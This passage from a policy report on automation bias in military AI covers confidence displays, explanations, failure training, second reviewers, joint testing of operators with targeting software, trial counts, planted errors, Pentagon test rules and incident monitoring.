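Other results are less encouraging. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one of the immediate designs displayed a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure, but this made no significant difference. Kokje and colleagues let 77 people call up a score for how similar two faces were. They seem to have asked for it mostly when they already doubted the AI, and they then rejected more of its correct answers.

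A displayed figure can also change behaviour even when it is wrong. In an earlier face-matching experiment that Kokje and colleagues describe, participants followed the same system more when the researchers claimed a higher accuracy for it. A better display would have made the overconfident Air Force targeting model more misleading. Buyers therefore need to check scores against real results before displaying them.

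Confidence scores would probably not have helped at Minab, because the software could have assigned a high score to its reading of a record that was wrong. Showing when a person had last compared the record with an image might have helped, and the date shown would have to be that of the image, because copying an old entry into a new database can make it look recent. Similarly, a display on USS Gettysburg that showed when IFF had last correctly identified a known friendly aircraft could have warned the crew that a missing reply meant little.

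There is little direct experimental evidence on displays of data age in targeting. Such displays would also flag many old records that are still correct, and if half the targets on a list carry a warning, staff will learn to click past it.

### Warnings graded by likelihood

A graded alarm has at least two levels of warning to show how likely a real threat is, while an ordinary alarm sounds the same whether the chance is 20 percent or 90. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared the two in a laboratory while participants also did another task. People with graded alarms trusted the system more, complied with more of its alarms and did better on both tasks. When participants could check the raw data, only those with ordinary alarms neglected their other task to do so.

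Grading could help the reviewer of the 67 alerts in the thousand-object example, 18 of which were real. Suppose the software marks 20 alerts as likely, and 15 of those are real. A reviewer with time for only 20 alerts could examine 15 hostile objects by choosing the ones marked likely, compared with about 5 by choosing at random. The other 3 hostile objects are among the remaining 47 alerts, and a unit that gets into the habit of ignoring that group will miss them every time. The experiment did not involve soldiers or targets, so it is uncertain how quickly a military unit would form such a habit.

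### When explanations help

Some critics of AI underrate explanations. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the personnel's reluctance to approve strikes based on AI and, according to the abstract that Schneier reproduces, also promoted more thoughtful evaluation. If that reluctance was leading people to reject good intelligence, removing it was an improvement. But a smaller gap in approvals between AI and human sources does not show that people approved the right strikes.

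Elsewhere, explanations have mostly made advice more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of its correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent but did not help people catch its errors. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, not a significant difference. Accuracy still rose because participants agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

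Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two agreed, displaying them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8 to 80.0 percent but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. When they conflicted, displaying them changed almost nothing. Agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct, because both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75 percent whether they agreed or not. A targeting screen that lists several matching feeds could similarly increase acceptance of both correct and wrong advice if the feeds all draw on one record.

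Persuasive AI explanations can also discourage people from acting. In an experiment reported in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, people screened ideas with AI advice. Narrative explanations made them especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an idea, even when the recommendation was wrong. The military equivalent would be a fluent explanation of why a radar track is harmless.

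Whether an explanation helps people catch errors seems to depend on how much work it saves them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) tested this with mazes. In the first study, 340 people identified a maze's exit with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

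The highlighted route reduced acceptance of wrong answers in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 mazes. Small mazes are easy to solve, so checking a route saves little effort. In a large maze, tracing a line to see whether it crosses a wall is far quicker than searching for the exit. A second study described the route in words ("left, up, right"), which people had to map onto the maze themselves, and this did not reduce over-reliance.

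*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) reviewed 29 published results and found a pattern that fits the maze results well. In 24 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer, such as a list of the factors the model had weighed most. Only the other five, which had checkable explanations, gave clear evidence that explanations made people and AI together better than either alone. The review classified experiments whose outcomes were already known, so the pattern needs testing on new tasks.

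For the farm truck, an outline around "tube-shaped objects" would explain the label without making it easier to check. A clear photograph from another angle might show whether the label was right. A language model that summarises intelligence could quote the line of the manifest behind each claim. With that quotation, the analyst who asked about the Chinese ship could have checked it against the original in a minute or two. Fok counts a quoted passage from a trusted source among the few kinds of explanation that allow a check.

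Even an explanation that people can check may be able to establish only one of two possible answers. A route that goes through a wall is wrong, but another route may exist. Similarly, a photograph of children in a playground is strong evidence that a building is not a barracks, but a photograph of an empty yard leaves the question open.

National Intelligence University (2023) reports that experienced professionals were more accurate when recommendations were more explainable, but engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Explanations can also leave part of the work to the user. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for shortest paths and 210 corrected short texts, and such partial explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI's suggestions.

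### Training people on failures

Telling people that a system can fail seems to help much less than letting them see it fail. Skitka's participants knew that their aid could err, and instructions to verify every message did not help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice than the others did, although the researchers concluded that the training might not be enough to prevent complacency altogether.

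An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally. The US Army added its 2003 incidents to Patriot training. Neither is a test of whether soldiers with such training make fewer mistakes.

Failure training could also teach people to reject correct output. Students in Dzindolet's research came to distrust reliable aids after seeing them make errors. An exercise in which half the alerts are false prepares people badly for a system that is right 95 percent of the time. Instructors could avoid this by mixing failures with many correct outputs, including some that look implausible, and counting both wrong outputs accepted and correct ones rejected as mistakes. This training takes longer because failures are rarer, and it has to be repeated whenever an update changes how the system fails.

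### A second reviewer with separate sources

In Skitka's study, pairs did no better than individuals, but both members of a pair saw the same screens. A reviewer with different sources might do better. Suppose two reviewers each reject 80 percent of the false alerts and 10 percent of the correct ones in the thousand-object example, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Hostile objects approved (of 18) | Harmless objects approved (of 49) |
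|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16 | 10 |
| Both must approve | 15 | 2 |
| Either can approve | 18 | 18 |

Requiring two people to approve an alert cuts wrongful approvals by four-fifths but means missing one or two more hostile objects. The extra work is moderate if the second person examines only the 26 alerts that the first approved. This rule suits strikes near civilians, while letting either person approve suits a warning that sends people to shelter.

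The benefit disappears if the second reviewer relies on the same record as the first. It may also shrink if each knows the other's answer, since the used-car participants took agreement as proof. No experiment has yet tested a second military reviewer with separate sources, but the idea appears in a 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to get as many air units as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. If time is short, they must assume the contact is an enemy, so the most rushed crews have no second source.

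### Shifting tasks with workload

Software can also take over work when a person is overloaded and hand some back when the person has stopped paying attention. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used the flight task from the 1993 experiment on complacency. For the first 40 minutes, participants caught few of the automation's failures. Some then monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes, and when the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures than participants who had never taken over.

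Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) later simulated a military reconnaissance mission with air and ground drones in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Participants had no target recognition software, had it all the time, or received it only when they began to miss changes on a map. Participants detected changes best and had the lowest workload under the third arrangement.

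Handing work back to operators takes effort and would be dangerous in the middle of an attack, so ten minutes of manual work during a quiet watch is more realistic. Switching also creates a new way to fail, because people can lose track of who is doing what, as the tactical director whose order fired a Patriot missile at an F/A-18 had.

### Which error each change reduces

| Change | Acceptance of wrong output | Rejection of correct output | Experiment on a military task |
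|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Usually falls | Mixed results | None that isolates it |
| Accurate, changing confidence | Falls | Probably falls | No, but one with instructor pilots |
| Graded warnings | Probably falls | Falls | No |
| Explanation of the model's reasoning | Unchanged or rises | Falls | Israeli experiments, without correct answers |
| Explanation people can check | Falls on hard tasks | Probably falls | No |
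| Training on failures | Probably falls | Could rise | No |
| Two approvals from separate sources | Should fall | Should rise | No |
| Shifting tasks with workload | Missed failures fall | Little evidence | Simulated drone mission |

Accurate confidence estimates, graded warnings and checkable evidence are the best candidates for reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance, because each helps people tell good output from bad. Most other changes make people more or less willing to agree with the machine, whether or not it is right. These changes can still help if a unit knows whether it tends to trust the machine too much or too little. For example, requiring a second approval would help a cell that approves almost everything, but could worsen the performance of an air-defence crew that ignores real alarms.

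### What operators cannot fix themselves

In a framework for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation. They recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design that accounts for human limits, and regular policy reviews as the technology changes.

Their user-level case is Tesla's driver assistance. In December 2023 the company recalled two million vehicles and sent out software with more prominent alerts, but it provided no training, and drivers could skip the written summary. Within months, regulators had opened a new investigation into the system and the update. At the design level, Boeing added software to the 737 Max that could act against the pilots' commands and did not explain it to them properly, so even highly trained pilots could not allow for it. Two crashes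 killed 346 people.

An analyst can open the original footage, ask for another sensor pass and report a fault, but cannot correct the official target database, redesign the display or decide how many targets the command will strike the next day. Training on automation bias would not have given the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado more time or a direct line to headquarters. Developers and buyers have to provide usable displays and confidence scores that match real accuracy, which costs least before they sign the contract.

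An officer's authority to question or delay a strike depends almost entirely on the organisation. The political scientist Yee-Kuang Heng, who writes about decisions to go to war, recommends formal "challenge functions", which assign people to question a group's assumptions. In a targeting cell, that could mean an officer whose refusals do not count against the unit's output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for every engagement that uses AI to generate targets, and a careful review of each target at every stage. Accountability may encourage officers to check targets, but it would be unfair to hold an officer accountable without giving them the power to delay a strike.

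Careful review at every stage also takes a lot of staff time. If Maven processes 5,000 targets a day and each needs ten minutes of review at each of three stages, review would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts. The Army's experimental targeting cell had 20 people. A commander who wants that standard of review has to find more reviewers or propose far fewer targets.

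## How can testing show whether a system and its operators will fail together?

Even after choosing a display, a training course and a number of reviewers, a commander does not know how often a wrong output will get past the reviewers. The developer can supply the software's error rate, and an exercise without the software can measure the reviewers' error rate. Multiplying the two rates can greatly underestimate how often both will fail on the same case.

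In Skitka's flight experiment, students with an aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3 percent of the same events. Suppose a tester knows that a warning system overlooks 1 percent of events and that its users miss 3 percent when working without it. Multiplying those rates, the tester would predict that the system and user would both miss 3 in 10,000 events. If users with the system behaved like the students with the aid, both would miss 41.

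The model and its human reviewer can also share weaknesses, so when the model misreads a dim image, the reviewer often does too. Failure-mode analysis can show where this might happen, but testers have to watch people use the system to learn how often it does. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that technical measures of a module or system may not reflect its performance in operations.

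### Measures for the pair

A joint test needs cases where the testers know the right answer, and operators who use the software as they would on duty. The table lists five measures and an easy mistake to make with each. "Output" includes silence, so if the system fails to raise an alarm when it should, that counts as a wrong output that the operator can accept.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Easy mistake |
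|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | Wrong outputs that operators followed, divided by all wrong outputs | Dividing by all cases, which makes the rate look tiny |
| Correct advice rejected | Correct outputs that operators overrode, divided by all correct outputs | Counting operators who kept an answer that matched the machine's |
| Time to notice a failure | Time from the start of the failure to the operator's first response | Leaving out operators who never noticed |
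| Recovery | Time until operators perform as well as they do without the aid, and the losses meanwhile | Stopping the clock when they switch the aid off |
| Mission outcome | Targets hit, own losses, civilian harm and delay, with and without the aid | Giving the aid the easier missions |

Average time to notice a failure can hide the worst crews if it leaves out those that never notice. If six of ten crews discover a dead IFF receiver within a minute and the other four, like USS Gettysburg's crew, never do, an average over the six will make the whole group look quick.

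Testers need to compare missions with and without the aid because people can follow most of its wrong advice and still make fewer errors overall than they would without it, as Skitka's students did. Each crew can run matched missions both ways, with half the crews starting with the aid so that practice does not favour either condition. Where it is safe, testers can also run the software alone. If the crew and software together do no better than the software alone, the human check adds delay but no protection.

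### How many trials are enough?

If the pair fails with probability *p* on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any value of *p* for which this chance is below 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

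A run of 300 trials without a failure supports only the claim that the pair fails less than once in 100 cases. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. Even a good pair, which fails only once in 10,000 cases, has about a one-in-four chance of failing the 3,000-trial test by having at least one failure.

Most targeting software errs too often for testers to expect a run without failures, so they have to estimate how often the system and its operators fail together. If the AI errs in 1 percent of cases and operators miss half of these errors, 4,000 cases will produce about 40 errors and 20 joint failures. Reviewing them would take 80 hours of operators' time at 72 seconds a case, the pace required by the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour for a cell of 20. The estimate would still be rough, because missing 20 of 40 errors is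 consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 34 to 66 percent.

Comparing two displays takes far more work. To have a good chance of detecting that a new display cuts the miss rate from 50 to 40 percent, testers need nearly 400 AI errors with each display. That means almost 40,000 cases, or about 800 hours, per display.

These figures also assume that trials are independent, which they often aren't in real tests. Three thousand video frames of one truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Operators differ in how much they check the system's output. If ten operators split the 40 errors evenly, and five accept everything while five check everything, the miss rate is 50 percent. Another group of ten might include eight who accept everything, which would raise the rate to 80 percent. Testing more operators would reduce this uncertainty much more than giving the same ten another thousand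 cases.

### Planting errors

Most of the 80 hours goes to cases where the machine is right. Testers can save time by planting wrong outputs. If one case in ten is wrong, an eight-hour shift of 400 cases contains the same 40 errors.

But operators may behave differently when the software is plainly unreliable. Suppose they become more alert and miss only 20 percent of the planted errors. A tester who combined that miss rate with the software's real error rate would predict 8 joint failures in 4,000 cases, when ordinary use would produce 20. Testers can limit this distortion by planting fewer errors and spreading them over weeks of routine work. They can also give different groups different error rates, such as 1, 3 and 10 percent, and see how the miss rate changes as errors become rarer.

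Airport security has long used a version of this method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener about each one afterwards. Doing the same in a live targeting queue is riskier. A reliable safeguard must stop any weapon from being used on a planted target, and a planted report of "nothing here" could hide a real launcher. Analysts who know about the planted items may also mistake a real anomaly for a test and not report it.

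The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Almost anyone will notice a bus labelled as a tank, so a unit that catches every error of that kind has learned little about whether it would notice pipes mistaken for launch tubes at dusk. Errors the model has made before are better test material. Testers can also plant a fault earlier in the chain, by putting an outdated building record into an exercise database or disabling a ship's IFF without telling the crew. In both exercises, the image model would pass its own test, and the joint test would show whether anyone noticed the fault.

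### What simulation leaves out

Simulation lets testers repeat a missile warning hundreds of times without endangering anyone, and change one condition at a time. But it contains only what its designers thought to include. A simulated radar without interference would not have produced the false missile track that led a Patriot battery to shoot down an F/A-18. Crews can also learn the designers' habits, and in the Aegis tests they could roughly predict the next threat. If the same generator produces the training data and the test images, the model will look better than it is.

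The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes an invented case that suggests what a useful simulation might contain. A drone operator is using an autonomous attack mode for only the third time in the field. Enemy vehicles are throwing up dust, her video is breaking up, and a teammate reports that another pilot has just lost the link to a drone on its final approach. She has to decide whether to keep steering or hand control to software that cannot tell friend from foe and that she cannot call off once the link drops.

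Testing the tracker alone would show how well it follows vehicles through dust, but not whether operators hand over to the software when it is likely to do better than they would. It also would not show whether operators know what the drone does if it loses its target. The drone might try to find the same vehicle again or choose another. The agency concludes that validation of such systems should include the operator.

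### What the rules require

US weapons policy already requires realistic tests and trained operators. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires tests against an enemy who adapts, and displays that distinguish the operator's actions from the system's. The armed services must monitor weapons for changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon again, both before formal development and before fielding, if changes to its algorithms take it outside what they approved. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks are exempt from this senior review but must still be tested.

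The directive leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to a senior official. It also does not cover decision-support software, so it would not have required Maven and the analysts who planned the strikes on Iran to be tested together.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline in early September. It also notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

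The Pentagon's operational test office, which tests equipment under realistic conditions, comes closest to requiring joint tests of systems and their operators. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies to AI-enabled systems in general, not only weapons. Testers must evaluate the model's interaction with the "human-machine team", including how often the system does its task correctly and how quickly it responds. They must also keep a set of test data, including unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs, that developers never see, so that developers can't tune the model to it.

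The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, because test procedures for them are not yet mature. This leaves out the kind of chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, although such models are among the fastest-spreading in military use.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that present models were not reliable enough. The company also refused to allow their use in mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to be free to use models for any lawful purpose, then blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

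Allied rules are more general. JSP 936, the British defence ministry's 2024 policy on dependable AI, and NATO's principles of responsible use both call for testing throughout a system's life. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which is not legally binding, says that states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". None of these texts limits how often operators may accept wrong advice. A state could meet the declaration's wording by giving operators a lecture, without testing whether they had become better at catching errors.

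### The case for fielding quickly

In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the US administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a strategy for accelerating military AI. The department told officials to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend. Under the strategy, the newest commercial models should reach troops within 30 days of public release. Officials must remove "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, and a new board, meeting monthly, can waive any requirement not set by law.

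There are good reasons to move quickly. An enemy that changes its jamming every few weeks can make a carefully tested drone useless before it arrives. Early use also reveals conditions that testers did not foresee, as happened when Maven's models were used in Ukrainian snow. The strategy calls for operator feedback "within days not years", which would help with the late user testing that Ding blames for dangerous air defence designs. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, also found that the Pentagon needed to update its testing policies to support faster delivery.

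CNAS argues that test safety rules should reflect the lower risk to people when a vehicle has no crew. That is reasonable on an empty range but less so near other vessels, as the capsizing of the support boat showed.

### The case against

Thirty days is enough for some useful testing. Running 3,000 cases at 72 seconds each takes 60 hours, which a small team could manage in a week. But those cases would cover only one set of conditions. Repeating them for ten combinations of terrain, weather and target would take 600 hours, and somebody would first have to establish the right answer to every case. A month is also too short to show much about how people will check the software after seeing it succeed for half a year.

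The waiver board could waive even the short test. Directive 3000.09 and the test manual are policy, so the board may be able to waive much of what they require, although US law separately requires operational tests of major weapons programmes.

The strategy also makes usage one of the main measures for deciding which AI systems keep their funding. Usage rises when software is good, but also when operators stop checking its output. A cell that approves every alert would score higher than one that rejects the false ones. The strategy pairs usage with "mission impact", which could correct this if it includes wrongful strikes and civilian harm, but would make the problem worse if it only counts targets struck.

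The Pentagon now has fewer people to notice whether a system and its operators will fail together. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI that same month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

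GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. But a project that has not planned for monitoring may fail to collect the records it will need later.

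The White House memorandum calls for rigorous testing, an AI test range and standard test methods within 120 days, while also ordering faster adoption. These aims can support each other. The Pentagon's 2022 policy, as GAO describes it, held that trustworthy AI would be adopted faster because users would hesitate less. Some F-16 units flew with Auto-GCAS switched off until they had reason to trust it.

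How much testing can wait until after a system is fielded depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how fast the enemy adapts. The argument for fielding quickly is strong for a guidance module that attacks vehicles a pilot has already identified, because a failure usually wastes a drone. It is weak for software that helps choose buildings to bomb, because fixed targets can usually wait another month and a later update can't undo the harm to people in a wrongly chosen building.

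### When the software changes

An update can make earlier joint tests misleading even if it makes the model more accurate. Suppose the old version errs in 100 of 10,000 cases, mostly at dusk, when operators have learned to be careful. They miss half of the errors, so there are 50 joint failures. The new version errs in only 70 cases, but mostly in daylight pictures that operators have stopped checking. They miss 90 percent of these errors, so joint failures rise to 63, even though a test of the model alone would show an improvement.

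Instead of starting again with each new version, testers can run the old and new versions on the same cases and have operators spend most of their time on those where the outputs differ. A unit can also run the new version in the background alongside the old one before anybody acts on it, and keep the old one ready in case the new one does worse. Operators need to be told what has changed, because they formed their habits with the previous version. The European Defence Agency similarly says its drone operator would have to adjust her expectations through training as newer versions behave differently.

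If a new model arrives every month or two, operators may never use one version long enough to learn its weaknesses. Releasing several small accuracy improvements together may therefore lead to better decisions than releasing each one as soon as it is ready.

### Monitoring and incident reports

The test manual requires evaluation to continue while a system is in use. To help identify joint failures, the record of each case should include the software version, its output, the evidence the operator opened, the decision, the time taken and what later proved true. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require such logs for decision-support systems, along with readable traces of the model's reasoning.

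The last item in the record is the hardest to get. Armed forces investigate some of the targets they strike, but seldom those they reject or never notice. In the thousand-object example, the careful reviewer approved 28 objects. Checking all 28 would reveal the 10 harmless ones, but not the 2 hostile objects that the software missed, which are among the 933 objects without an alert. Checking a random 100 of those 933 would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one. Auditors would need larger samples, or months of small ones, to learn how often the software and its users overlook hostile objects.

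Approval rates and decision times are available immediately but hard to interpret. A reviewer who accepts 200 alerts in a row may have stopped checking them, or all 200 may have been correct. Testers can distinguish the two by planting a few false alerts and seeing whether the reviewer rejects them.

A good incident system would also collect near misses, such as the one involving the Chinese ship. It has to get each report to someone who can correct the fault, which did not happen with the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school. Operators are more likely to report their own mistakes if doing so does not automatically lead to punishment.

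The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response", but its public text does not mention incidents again and leaves reporting requirements to a later policy. The definition covers degraded performance, lost data, malfunctions and attacks on AI systems. It might not cover a case in which the software worked as designed, but the record was wrong and the staff expected a warning that never came.

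Counts of reports also need to be divided by the number of outputs reviewed. If one unit files 12 reports after reviewing 50,000 outputs and another files 3 after reviewing 2,000, the second unit's rate is about six times higher. That could mean that its software is worse, or that its analysts check more of what they see.
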